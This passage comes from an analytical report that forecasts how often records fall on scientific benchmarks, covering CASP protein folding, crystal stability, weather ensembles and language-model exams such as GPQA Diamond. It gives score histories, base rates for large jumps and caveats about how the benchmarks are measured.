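where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, and P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages within 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. If the four percentages are 40, 60, 80 and 100, the score is 70. A random prediction typically scores between 20 and 30. Above about 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 75 many of the atomic details are too.

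CASP keeps the scoring rule but uses new proteins each time, so scores can rise because the proteins are easier. The most important proteins here are the "free-modelling" targets, for which a sequence search finds no known structure to use as a template. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found only very small differences in the average difficulty of these targets between CASP11 and CASP13, so easier proteins probably don't explain the gains of those years.

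CASP's rankings are a poor guide to progress. They use z-scores, which measure how far a group is above the average for its own round, so the winner of a stagnant round can have as high a z-score as the winner of a breakthrough round. Average GDT_TS is a better measure of progress. For the first nine rounds, a forecaster should use the scores that CASP recalculated in 2019 with updated programs. CASP's *TS Analysis* draws on these scores.

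### From ten flat years to AlphaFold

Accuracy rose quickly from a very low start in the first few rounds of CASP, then barely changed for about ten years before CASP10 in 2012. One obstacle was predicting which amino acids touch each other in the folded chain. When two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so correlated mutations across related proteins are evidence of contact. But if A touches B and B touches C, then A and C will also look correlated, even if they don't touch. For many years, only about 20% of the contacts that the best methods predicted were real.

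Statistical methods that considered all pairs of amino acids at once dealt with much of this problem. They improved precision slightly at CASP11 in 2014, and the best precision nearly doubled to 47% at CASP12 in 2016. Deep neural networks raised it to 70% at CASP13, a log-odds gain of 0.97, which is more than four times the median first gain on the machine learning benchmarks that Erdil and Sevilla studied.

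More accurate contact predictions led to more accurate structures. Google DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018 with AlphaFold, which predicted a range of likely distances for each pair of amino acids instead of just whether they touched. It then adjusted the chain to fit those distances. AlphaFold came first by an unusually wide margin.

AlQuraishi, the biologist who called this advance "two CASPs in one", explained the estimate in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018). He calculated the average gain per round in the top groups' mean GDT_TS on free-modelling targets from CASP10 to CASP12, then extended that trend to CASP13. The second-best group had improved by almost exactly the expected amount, and AlphaFold by about 1.8 times that amount.

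AlQuraishi told readers to take the comparison with "a mountainful of salt" because it used only the last few rounds as its baseline. He also noted that target difficulty varies and that GDT_TS measures a protein's general shape. AlphaFold was much further from solving the problem on a stricter version of the score. Neither version measures whether a model correctly places the few atoms that matter for a protein's function.

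The relative size of AlphaFold's 2018 gain depends heavily on the baseline. AlQuraishi also wrote that the gain from CASP11 to CASP12 was about as large, in absolute terms, as the one in 2018. AlphaFold's gain was therefore 1.8 times the average of the previous two rounds but about the same as the gain in the previous round alone. If the gains at CASP11 and CASP12 were a and b, then 1.8 × (a + b)/2 = b, so a was only about a ninth of b. Including the five flat rounds before CASP11 would make AlphaFold's gain about six times the average. Since CASP is held every two years, the gain equals about two years of progress at the previous round's rate, nearly four at the two-round average, or almost thirteen at the seven-round average.

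### A forecast and its outcome

In his 2018 essay, AlQuraishi also forecast that if the trend continued, the mean GDT_TS might reach about 85 in two more rounds, and the field could then call the problem of predicting a protein's general shape solved. He saw no real reason to assume that the trend would continue.

At CASP14 in 2020, one round after the first AlphaFold competed, AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 (AlQuraishi, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, 2020). It made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets, whereas the first AlphaFold had been best on about a third. Only five of its 93 predictions scored below 70. The organisers declared the problem solved for single protein chains.

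The median covers easy targets as well as hard ones, so it isn't directly comparable with the forecast of 85. But AlQuraishi was sure he had been too cautious. He had not expected scores above 90 for most targets until the late 2020s. Even when he heard that DeepMind would declare the problem solved, he guessed a median of around 80.

His forecast was much more accurate for the other groups than for AlphaFold 2. In 2018 he had extrapolated the trend and expected a typical error of 4 ångströms by 2022. He judged from the second-best group's results at CASP14 that this would have been about right. AlphaFold 2, which set the record, had a typical error of 1.6 ångströms.

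### Complexes, then a plateau

After CASP14 the organisers dropped some categories, including contact prediction, and added others where methods were still weak. The next jump came at CASP15 in 2022, in protein complexes, which consist of several chains bound together. CASP's call for targets describes an "enormous increase" in the accuracy of these predictions. Two new categories, RNA structures and ligands (small molecules, such as drugs, that bind to a protein), had no such success, and classical methods still did better than deep learning in both.

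At CASP16 in 2024, performance reached what the organisers call a plateau. CASP's *groups analysis* lists average scores on up to 84 protein domains, the units into which assessors divide larger proteins. The best average among groups that attempted all 84 was 87.6. DeepMind's newer model, AlphaFold 3, averaged 86.3 on 83 of them when run as an automatic server. Some groups averaged higher on fewer domains, including one that reached 94.7 on three. The 87.6 doesn't show that accuracy had fallen since 2020, because it is a mean, whereas the 2020 score was a median on different proteins.

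GDT_TS scores for single proteins have little room left to rise. The score measures the accuracy of the backbone, the protein's main chain. According to *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025), backbone predictions have barely any room for improvement, although local details and the effects of mutations remain difficult to predict.

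Predictions of protein complexes have far more room for improvement than those of single proteins. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classes more than 30% of the targets as highly challenging, particularly antibodies bound to antigens. Each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of these targets. One reason is that an antibody and its antigen lack the shared evolutionary history that leaves correlated mutations, and *Evaluating Deep Learning Based Structure Prediction Methods on Antibody-Antigen Complexes* notes that AlphaFold 2 is less accurate without that signal. One team beat the others on antibody-antigen complexes by a wide margin, according to Boston University's *Vajda, Kozakov and colleagues part of CASP-winning team in protein multimers category*. A wide lead within one round could reflect either a large advance over earlier results or weak competition.

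### CASP17

The CASP17 results came out at the end of November 2026. CASP (2026) had chosen the categories to encourage breakthroughs in areas where deep learning had not yet produced them, including antibody complexes, ligands and RNA. Xinhua reported that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took first place for single proteins, complexes overall and immune complexes, the category that includes antibodies (Mao and Yang, 2026, *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*). The team's system runs several prediction engines in parallel and picks the best of the structures they produce.

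The Xinhua report on CASP17 gives rankings but no scores, and it doesn't mention ligands. Every round has a winner, so rankings alone can't show whether scores jumped in any category. A forecaster needs the scores from the assessors' tables, which CASP publishes online, before adding CASP17 to the history. Until then, CASP17 should count as missing data, because treating it as a round without a jump would bias the base rate downward.

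Each of the three weak categories had a clear shortcoming at CASP16 that later results can be compared with. For antibody complexes, the success rate on the hardest targets was about a quarter. For ligands, deep learning often fell short of experimental accuracy, especially where there was little similar data to learn from. Deep learning methods for RNA were usually no better than classical ones, and both failed badly when no similar structure was known.

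The new targets may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the most informative comparison is with an older method run on the same targets. This comparison is easier to make for complexes in CASP17, because a team called MassiveFold supplied large sets of AlphaFold-based predictions. Small samples also make it hard to measure progress between rounds. A tally CASP published during the season shows 35 RNA targets. If scores vary between targets with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over 35 targets has a standard error of 3.4 points, so a gain of two or three points from one round to the next would be little evidence of improvement.

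### Coding agents try to fold proteins

*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, December 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI agents that write and run code can predict protein structures. Twelve agents from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a fixed amount of time to predict the structures of targets from CASP16, and were not allowed to use other neural networks such as AlphaFold. The best agent, which ran on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, averaged a GDT_TS of 56.9 with access to databases of known sequences and structures. Without those databases it averaged 24.1, about what a random prediction gets.

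The agents came close to AlphaFold 3 on proteins with a close template in the databases. When a search found no template, their average score was less than half of AlphaFold 3's. They were also poor at judging their own work, as the standard energy calculations were barely better than chance at picking the better of an agent's two attempts. The answers to CASP16 were already public, so this was not a blind test, but the closed-book score suggests that the agents had not memorised many of them.

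An average of 56.9 is impressive for systems not built for this task, and it is higher than the field's specialists achieved on hard targets for many years. It is still far below the CASP records. A forecast for CASP itself would be different, because the contest lets entrants use any neural network, and an agent that can run AlphaFold could start from its predictions.

### How often a round brings a jump

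Counting jumps requires some judgement because the published accounts describe some gains only in words. The longest counts here begin with CASP6 in 2004, during the flat decade, because the first rounds improved from such a low start that they are a poor guide to later ones.

| What counts as a jump | Rounds | Jumps | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any visible gain on single proteins | CASP6–16 | 4 of 11 | 36% | 11–69% |
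| A gain on single proteins about as large as AlphaFold's in 2018, or larger | CASP6–16 | 3 of 11 | 27% | 6–61% |
| A gain that leads the organisers to declare the problem solved | CASP6–16 | 1 of 11 | 9% | 0–41% |
| As in the second row, but starting in 2014 | CASP11–16 | 3 of 6 | 50% | 12–88% |
| As in the second row, but starting in 2022 | CASP15–16 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0–84% |
| A large gain on single proteins or complexes | CASP6–16 | 4 of 11 | 36% | 11–69% |

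A reasonable base rate for a large jump is therefore about one round in four, but the data are compatible with anything from one in seventeen to three in five. Counting CASP12 among the three large jumps is also open to dispute. In AlQuraishi's figures its gain is on a par with CASP13's, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues saw very limited overall improvement in most of the rounds just before 2018. AlQuraishi followed the top groups on free-modelling targets, while Kryshtafovych and colleagues looked at the best prediction anyone made for each target, easy or hard. Without CASP12, the rate is 2 of 11, or 18%.

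The intervals also assume that rounds are independent, which they don't appear to be. The three large jumps in single-protein prediction came in consecutive rounds, and three jumps placed at random among eleven rounds would be consecutive only about 5% of the time. A large jump was followed by another in two of three cases, while a round without one was followed by a large jump in only one of seven. After a round without a large jump, a forecast for the next round should therefore probably start closer to 14% (one in seven) than to 27% (three in eleven), although seven cases are very few.

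Newer categories give a similar rate. In the two rounds since CASP14, complexes had one jump and single proteins had none. RNA and ligands each allow one comparison between rounds, and the organisers' descriptions suggest no jump in either, though for ligands this is partly a guess. The total is one jump in six comparisons, or 17%. A jump in at least one category is much more likely than a jump in any particular one. If four categories were independent and each had a 17% chance, the chance of at least one jump would be 52%. The true figure is probably lower, because one new method can improve several categories at once, so jumps tend to occur together.

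### What came before the jumps

New data played a small part. AlQuaraishi observed in 2018 that new protein structures were not appearing any faster than before, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that adding gene sequences from environmental samples had helped only modestly. In crystal stability, by contrast, much larger training sets helped raise the record in 2024.

A new method preceded each of the four large jumps, and three of these methods had already shown some success in public. The statistical approach behind the 2016 gain had produced a small improvement two years earlier. Contestants had tried using deep learning to predict contacts at CASP12, and published results looked promising well before CASP13. Before CASP15, DeepMind had published AlphaFold 2 and its code, so other groups could build on it. A forecaster who followed the field closely could have given a jump higher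 odds each time.

CASP14 was much harder to foresee. DeepMind was known to be a strong competitor, but AlphaFold 2 worked quite differently from its predecessor, and outsiders didn't learn how well it did until the results came out. The size of the 2018 gain was also a surprise. A few weeks before those results, some researchers were saying that an academic, Jinbo Xu, would win.

Warning signs are easy to find after a jump, so the cases where similar signs appeared and no jump followed matter too. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, could handle ligands, RNA and DNA. It looked like the kind of new method that had preceded earlier jumps, but CASP16 was a plateau.

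A well-funded entrant helps, but large gains occurred at CASP12 without one. AlQuraishi attributed about half of AlphaFold's improvement in 2018 to simple ideas and half to sophisticated engineering, and thought DeepMind's resources had let it test ideas unusually fast. He warned that the boost might not recur because a company like DeepMind joins a field for the first time only once, but a larger boost followed in 2020.

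DeepMind may now be less likely to produce another surprise as large as AlphaFold. DeepTech's *AlphaFold团队散场背后，是蛋白质AI发展的停滞* (2026) reports that the company broke up the original AlphaFold team on 29 July 2026. Most of the researchers had moved to other projects over the previous year, and about a quarter of the authors who were permanent staff had left the company. The AlphaFold project remains open. DeepMind's reported explanation is that it is moving from teams built around one grand challenge to general scientific systems based on its Gemini models. Those systems could still produce a surprise of that size.

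DeepTech also reports that Carlos Outeiral, an Oxford biochemist who reviewed the AlphaFold 2 paper, argues that progress has slowed because models have already extracted most of the information in correlated mutations. Drugs have no evolutionary history to provide such information. In a 2025 experiment, researchers altered the pocket where the protein CDK2 binds ATP, first removing the side chains that hold ATP in place and then nearly filling the pocket with bulky ones. AlphaFold 3 and three similar models still tended to place ATP in its usual position, which suggests that they relied more on memorized examples than on the physics of binding.

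For ligands, new data may matter more than they did for single proteins. The OpenBind project has released an open model and 717 new structures of proteins with ligands attached (Colbert, 2026, *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*). Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that shares a parent company with DeepMind, has reported more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a test of unfamiliar proteins and ligands. Outeiral considers its system closer to an "AlphaFold 3.5" than a real leap. Isomorphic has not published the system's full design or training data, so other groups can't build on it as they did on AlphaFold 2, and its gains will show up in CASP only if the company enters.

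## Materials, chemistry and weather

Anyone with a new model for crystals or weather can publish its score at any time, whereas protein predictors compete in CASP every two years. A forecaster can therefore count records per year for materials and weather, instead of measuring how much the best score improves from one round to the next.

### Crystal stability

Matbench Discovery starts from known crystals with some elements swapped for similar ones. In a real crystal, the atoms would then shift until their energy reached a minimum. A model has to predict that minimum energy from the unshifted structure. The crystal counts as stable if that energy is no higher than the convex hull, the lowest energy that known materials made of the same elements can reach. Matbench Discovery's *Crystal Stability Prediction Metrics* explains that the hull always comes from density functional theory. A model's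 error on some element therefore isn't cancelled by the same error in the energies of competing materials.

Most candidates lie close to the hull, so small errors in predicted energy cause many to be misclassified as stable or unstable. M3GNet, the first record-holder, was off by an average of 0.075 electronvolts per atom, and the current one is off by 0.017. The leaderboard also gives a "discovery acceleration factor", which is the precision divided by the share of all candidates that are stable. It measures how many times as many stable crystals a chemist would find by following the model as by picking at random. M3GNet scored 2.9 and the current record-holder scores 6.1; the maximum is about 6.5.

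This table adds log-odds gains and training data to the record history from Matbench Discovery. "Structures" counts every arrangement of atoms in the training data, usually including many arrangements of the same crystal.

| Date | Model | F1 | Margin | Log-odds gain | Training structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | M3GNet | 0.569 | – | – | 0.19 million |
| March 2023 | CHGNet | 0.613 | 0.044 | 0.18 | 1.6 million |
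| July 2023 | MACE-MP-0 | 0.669 | 0.056 | 0.24 | 1.6 million |
| February 2024 | NequIP-GNoME | 0.829 | 0.160 | 0.87 | 89 million |
| 11 October 2024 | ORB v2 MPA | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.41 | 32 million |
| 18 October 2024 | eqV2 M | 0.917 | 0.037 | 0.41 | 102 million |
| March 2025 | eSEN-30M-OAM | 0.925 | 0.008 | 0.11 | 113 million |
| April 2026 | EquiformerV3+DeNS-OAM | 0.931 | 0.006 | 0.09 | 113 million |
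| October 2026 | DPA-4.1-Max-OAM-PFT | 0.935 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 113 million |

Eight new records in 4.2 years is a rate of 1.9 a year. The median margin was 0.04 in F1, or 0.21 in log-odds. The largest was about four times the median on either scale.

Even this well-kept history has some doubtful entries. The leaderboard dates MACE-MP-0 to July 2023, but Riebesell and colleagues say the score belongs to a version from that December. An early draft of their paper ranked MACE below CHGNet and M3GNet, so MACE probably broke the record several months later than the listed date.

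The list of records may also be missing one. The software's release notes, collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of matbench-discovery*, show that the model MatterSim joined the benchmark before the first Orb models. The leaderboard now lists only a MatterSim version from December 2024, with an F1 of 0.862. If the earlier version scored about the same, it held the record before ORB v2 MPA. Adding it would raise the rate of new records to 2.1 a year and lower the median log-odds gain to 0.18, making the largest gain nearly five times the median.

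### New data or new designs?

Many groups train the same design twice, once on the benchmark's standard data (MPtrj, with 1.6 million structures) and once on a combined set about 70 times larger. Comparing the two versions separates the effect of more data from that of better design. The larger set raised eSEN's F1 from 0.831 to 0.925 and EquiformerV3's from 0.863 to 0.931. Across five designs whose two versions were about the same size, the extra data raised F1 by 0.75 to 0.98 in log-odds. Each of these gains is larger than the improvement from any single record except the one in February 2024.

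Most of the margin of that record, set by NequIP-GNoME, probably came from data as well. SevenNet has a similar design and mostly the same settings, but it was trained only on MPtrj and reached 0.724. The gain from 0.724 to NequIP-GNoME's 0.829 is 0.61, about 70% of the record's margin. Data's share may be lower, because the GNoME model was also about 19 times larger than SevenNet.

To see what design contributes, we can list the records among models trained only on MPtrj:

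| Date | Model | F1 | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | CHGNet | 0.613 | – |
| July 2023 | MACE-MP-0 | 0.669 | 0.24 |
| July 2024 | SevenNet | 0.724 | 0.26 |
| 14 October 2024 | ORB v2 MPtrj | 0.765 | 0.22 |
| 18 October 2024 | eqV2 S DeNS | 0.815 | 0.30 |
| March 2025 | eSEN-30M-MP | 0.831 | 0.11 |
| October 2025 | MatRIS-10M-MP | 0.847 | 0.12 |
| April 2026 | EquiformerV3+DeNS-MP | 0.863 | 0.13 |

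These records also arrived at a rate of 1.9 a year, but their margins are much more even, with the largest only 1.4 times the median. The unusually large jump in the full history disappears when the training data are held fixed.

Over the whole period, better designs still contributed more than data did. Going from CHGNet to EquiformerV3 on the same data gained 1.38, and training EquiformerV3 on the larger dataset added 0.76, so design accounts for nearly two-thirds of the total. That share includes any effect of model size, since EquiformerV3 has 73 times as many parameters as CHGNet. *ILMlip* (2026) describes a family of models whose F1 rises from 0.75 for the smallest to 0.91 for the largest, a gain of 1.2. But size can't explain everything, because the *MatRIS* (2026) model that reached 0.847 on the standard data beat eSEN with a third as many parameters.

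The last three record-holders all trained on essentially the same large dataset, and their median gain is 0.09. A forecaster who expects no major new dataset should start from 0.09 rather than 0.21. A new dataset is a reason to allow for a larger gain, but it doesn't guarantee a record. For example, Prophet-OAME-MBD, which entered in September 2026, had trained on 324 million structures, nearly three times as many as the record-holders, and scored 0.928.

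Averaging several models is also an easy way to gain a few thousandths. *ILMlip* reports that averaging five models raised F1 by 0.009 over a single model and took five times as much compute to run. The single model's F1 was only about 0.84, where points are easier to gain, but the improvement in log-odds is still 0.07, about the same as the latest record's.

### What a crystal record is worth

The three records since October 2024 have made little difference to a chemist who follows the models' suggestions. When eqV2 M labels a crystal stable, it is right 92.4% of the time, compared with 93.1% for the current record-holder. But the newer model finds about 94% of the stable crystals instead of 91%, or nearly 1,000 more.

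Other properties have improved much more. The leaderboard's κSRME metric measures the relative error in predicting how well crystals conduct heat. Heat conduction depends on how sharply the energy changes when atoms move, which a model can get wrong even if it ranks crystals correctly by energy. When eqV2 M took the F1 record in October 2024, its κSRME was 1.77, worse than the 1.41 of M3GNet from two years earlier. By March 2025 the best error was 0.17, and by September 2026 it was 0.065. After March 2025 the κSRME record was broken seven times and the F1 record only twice, so a forecaster looking only at F1 would have concluded that progress had almost stopped.

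The overall leader may not hold the F1 record. PET-OAM-XL, a Swiss model, took first place on the combined score in early 2026 with an F1 of 0.924, just below the 0.925 that eSEN had reached ten months earlier. Its developers write in *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) that public benchmarks should not be the only measure of a model's usefulness. *FACTO* (2026) explains that the leaderboard has since added combined scores for simulations of moving atoms and for pairs of atoms, and that both scores take running time into account.

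None of these scores measures whether anyone can make the material. An F1 of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the calculations, and the candidates would still need to be tested in a laboratory. Riebesell and colleagues list several reasons why a crystal that passes the test might not exist in that form. The standard calculations use small repeating units, so they can show atoms as ordered when they would be disordered in a real sample. They also apply at absolute zero and can settle on an arrangement that would not hold if the atoms were slightly displaced. Many of the "stable" crystals are also no longer stable when compared with each other. About 42,000 crystals in the full collection, before the removal of duplicates, have energies on or below the hull of known materials, but only about 20,000 remain on the hull once the new crystals are included.

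### Open Catalyst

The Open Catalyst Project has built a similar benchmark for chemistry. Its models predict how molecules sit on a surface, which helps chemists look for materials that speed up industrial reactions. The project has released two datasets, OC20 and OC22, and divides the problem into several tasks. In one, a model predicts the energy and forces for a given arrangement of atoms. In two others, it gets only the starting arrangement and predicts either the energy after the atoms have settled or their final positions.

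A model can lead on one Open Catalyst task without leading on the others, so "the Open Catalyst record" is too vague for a bet. Each task and dataset needs its own list of records, with margins in ln(e₁/e₂) wherever the score is an error. Such a list would be hard to compare with Matbench Discovery's, which deliberately ranks models with different kinds of training data together.

Open Catalyst also shows that a model can be useful before it reaches its target. According to Riebesell and colleagues, the project's models had not become accurate enough to replace density functional theory entirely. But they made the search much faster by narrowing down the candidates, leaving the slower density functional theory calculations to confirm the best ones.

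### How weather forecasts are scored

Physics-based forecasts simulate the atmosphere on a supercomputer. AI forecasts are usually compared with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which runs a single high-resolution forecast, HRES, and an ensemble, ENS, of about 50 forecasts with slightly different starting conditions. Google evaluates its own models against both on WeatherBench 2, a benchmark it developed with ECMWF.

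For a single forecast, the common score is the root-mean-square error. For an ensemble it is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

Here the x's are the ensemble's members, y is what happened, and the second average covers all pairs, including each member paired with itself. Lower scores are better. Suppose an ensemble has two members, 18°C and 22°C, and the actual temperature is 22°C. The first term is 2 and the second is 1, so the score is 1. A single forecast of 20°C would have scored 2. If the temperature had been 20°C, the single forecast would have scored a perfect 0 and the ensemble would still have scored 1. Spreading out an ensemble therefore improves its score only when the weather is uncertain.

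Evaluators compute a separate score for each "target", which is a combination of a variable, a height in the atmosphere and a lead time. One target might be humidity at a certain pressure five days ahead. Developers then report the share of targets on which the new model does better, and often the average reduction in error.

Physics-based weather forecasts have traditionally gained about one day of skill per decade, according to research cited in *WeatherNext 3* (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026), so a five-day forecast is now about as good as a four-day forecast was ten years ago. This rate, about 2.4 hours a year, is convenient for converting gains in skill into years of progress.

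### The learned models

The first learned models to rival ECMWF, among them GraphCast in 2023 and later Aurora, mostly produced a single forecast. Beating HRES on root-mean-square error is a different achievement from beating ENS on CRPS, so single forecasts and ensembles need separate histories. Ensembles matter more to most forecasting services, and their records are easier to compare:

| Date | Model | Compared with | Targets won on CRPS | Typical cut in CRPS |
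|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GenCast | ENS | over 96% | 17% for land temperature |
| June 2025 | WeatherNext 2 | GenCast | 99.9% | 6.5% |
| September 2026 | WeatherNext 3 | WeatherNext 2 | a majority | about 5% |

All three models come from Google. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures for WeatherNext 2, which its developers first called FGN, and the share for the operational version of GenCast. The 17% is a later estimate for temperatures near the ground three days ahead. Rasp and colleagues give no exact share for WeatherNext 3 at upper levels of the atmosphere, though it won on every surface variable.

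The share of targets on which a model wins is a poor guide to the size of its gains. WeatherNext 2 won on almost every target, but its average margin was 6.5% and its largest was 18%. A model that was only 1% better on every target would win on all of them. A bet on a "large improvement" would be better defined by the average reduction in error over a named list of targets.

Several other strong results were not records. In July 2025, *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reported a model that beat ENS using a sixtieth of the computing and roughly matched GenCast, but WeatherNext 2 had overtaken GenCast the month before. In October 2026, *Efficient probabilistic weather forecasting at quarter-degree resolution* (2026) presented a model called Astra. In a comparison on a coarse grid, Astra beat ENS on all 600 targets and GenCast on 513 (86%), but by then the record had been broken twice since GenCast. Counting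 every claim to beat "the state-of-the-art GenCast" as a record would therefore give too high a total.

Rasp and colleagues estimate that WeatherNext 3's gain of about 5% is worth six hours of lead time. At the traditional rate of one day per decade, that gain would take two and a half years. It took about 15 months, so forecasts were improving roughly twice as fast as before. Forecasts of tropical cyclone paths improved much faster. WeatherNext 2 predicted them three days ahead about as well as GenCast did two days ahead, though part of this gain arose because the software that traces cyclones works better on forecasts with shorter time steps.

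New data mattered here too. WeatherNext 3 takes in satellite images directly and was trained on weather station data, whereas WeatherNext 2 had only ECMWF's reconstructions of the atmosphere. At stations that neither model had trained on, WeatherNext 3's temperature error was up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's at short lead times. Its rain forecasts improved on earlier models by up to 60% when scored against a satellite product that it had also trained on, up to 30% against US radar, and up to 10% against rain gauges, which is the safest figure to use in forecasting future records.

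A stronger baseline can shrink a gain just as much. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested temperature forecasts over land in 2022. Three days ahead, GenCast's CRPS was 17% lower than the raw ECMWF ensemble's, and the table uses this estimate. But weather services rarely issue raw output. A standard statistical correction lowered the ensemble's CRPS by 14%, which reduces GenCast's lead to about 3.5%. WeatherNext 2's CRPS was 25% lower than the raw ensemble's and about 13% lower than the corrected ensemble's.

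### Extreme weather

Researchers disagree about whether these records carry over to extreme weather. A 2026 study by Zhang and others, as described by Wessel and colleagues, found that learned models underestimate record-breaking heat and that physics-based models do better. That study mainly tested single forecasts. A model trained to minimise squared error learns to predict the average of the possible outcomes. If 32°C and 40°C are equally likely, it will predict 36°C and miss the record if the temperature reaches 40°C. HRES, a physics-based model, simulates only one possible future, so it will sometimes predict 40°C and can look better on record days for that reason alone.

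Wessel and colleagues compared ensembles instead, and the learned models did better. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the ECMWF ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. WeatherNext 2 also scored 24% better on the predicted probability of a record three days ahead. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that learned models are generally weak at forecasting heat, and the explanation for the earlier finding is convincing.

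The result depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. Two standard reconstructions of the 2022 weather, both from ECMWF, often disagree about where and when heat records were broken. Only 51% of the records in the older one, and 40% of those in the newer one, appear in both. Checked against the older reconstruction, the ECMWF ensemble beat both learned models on that probability score at some lead times. Checked against weather station data, the learned models did better again, but by a smaller margin. About half of the station records were hotter than every forecast in WeatherNext 2's ensemble, so it gave no warning of the full heat in those cases. The test covers a single year, and ECMWF has since upgraded its ensemble.

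WeatherNext 3's rain record covers drizzle and ordinary rain but not the downpours that cause floods. Rasp and colleagues stopped their evaluation at 4 millimetres in six hours because heavier falls are too rare to score reliably. The model's individual forecasts contain faint hexagonal patterns and sudden jumps in temperature every six hours. The training score is calculated separately for each place and time, so a model can score well without producing a realistic map. These flaws matter little to someone who wants the chance of rain in one town, but more to someone feeding a single forecast into another simulation.

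### Rates and margins compared

| | Crystals, any data | Crystals, standard data | Weather ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New records | 8 in 4.2 years | 7 in 3.7 years | 2 in about 3 years |
| Arrival rate per year | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Median margin | 0.21 log-odds | 0.22 log-odds | 6.5% |
| Largest margin | 0.87 log-odds | 0.30 log-odds | 17% |
| Largest ÷ median | 4.1 | 1.4 | 2.6 |

The rate of new weather records excludes GenCast, because the count starts from its record, but the margins include its lead over ENS. The margins also combine results for a single variable with averages over many. When GenCast is measured against the corrected ensemble, its lead is the smallest of the three margins, and the largest is only 1.3 times the median. Three margins support little more than a rough guess that the next record will cut errors by about 5%.

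Neither field has had a gain ten times its median. Gains that large should occur about once in fifty records on machine learning benchmarks, and at that rate eleven records would include none 80% of the time. Eleven records without one are also compatible with a true rate as high as 24%. The crystal history matches the fitted spread of gains quite well, since the largest of eight gains should typically be four or five times the median.

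For crystals, a gain ten times the median gain since 2025 would raise the F1 record from 0.935 to about 0.97, while ten times the median gain over the whole history would raise it to 0.99.

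## Language models on science exams

A single language-model release can set records on many exams at once. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came out in June 2026, it set the highest score on five of the ten tests in Artificial Analysis's main index (2026). Anthropic called it state of the art on "nearly all tested benchmarks". The independent count is better for estimating a base rate, since a developer chooses which results to show.

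Even a very strong new model may not set a record on every benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in early September 2026, reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on the hacking test ExploitBench. But according to the software company Vellum, which reviewed the launch figures, the model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

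Companies also affect when records fall by delaying or withdrawing models. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra earlier in the year because of its hacking ability, according to The Next Web (2026). Anthropic temporarily withdrew Fable 5 after its launch, which could have changed the outcome of any forecasting question limited to publicly available models.

### GPQA Diamond

GPQA Diamond appeared in November 2023. These are the records since then, starting with the best model available at the time:

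| Model release | Model | Score | Margin (points) | Log-odds gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 42% | – | – |
| February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 5 | 0.20 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 49% | 2 | 0.08 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54% | 5 | 0.20 |
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 62% | 8 | 0.33 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 77% | 15 | 0.72 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 3 | 0.18 |
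| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 4 | 0.27 |
| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (update) | 85% | 1 | 0.08 |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 | 87% | 2 | 0.17 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 3.5 | 0.39 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.5% | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% | 1.0 | 0.25 |

No single evaluator covers the whole period, so the scores up to Grok 4 come from Epoch AI, the next two from Vals AI and the last from Artificial Analysis. Each margin is the difference between two scores from the same evaluator. Gemini 3 Pro's margin is its lead over the 88.1% that Vals AI measured for Grok 4, and GPT-6 Astra's is its lead over 95.3%, the previous best score from Artificial Analysis.

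Twelve new records in just under three years is about four a year, twice the rate for crystal stability. Four companies set all of them. The median margin was 3.7 points, or 0.23 in log-odds, which is close to the median for crystals. Four of the twelve margins are smaller than one standard error, so those four are weak evidence of real progress.

The gains did not shrink as records accumulated. In Erdil and Sevilla's model, the twelfth gain should be about a quarter the size of the first, but the median gain here was 0.20 for the first six records and 0.26 for the last six. The late gains are less certain because, when scores are near the top of a 198-question exam, a few questions make a large difference in log-odds. Still, this history is a reason to check the model's shrinking medians before applying them to language models.

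GPQA Diamond took about two years to saturate. In December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tied with Gemini 3 Pro on Vals AI's test. Gemini 3.1 Pro then took the lead, but Vals AI's final list, from September 2026, has fourteen other models from seven companies within three points of it. By then, which model held the record could depend on who ran the exam. Vals AI's list puts Gemini 3.8 Flash a point behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Artificial Analysis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 95.3%, higher than the 94.1% that LabIndex reports as Artificial Analysis' June score for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

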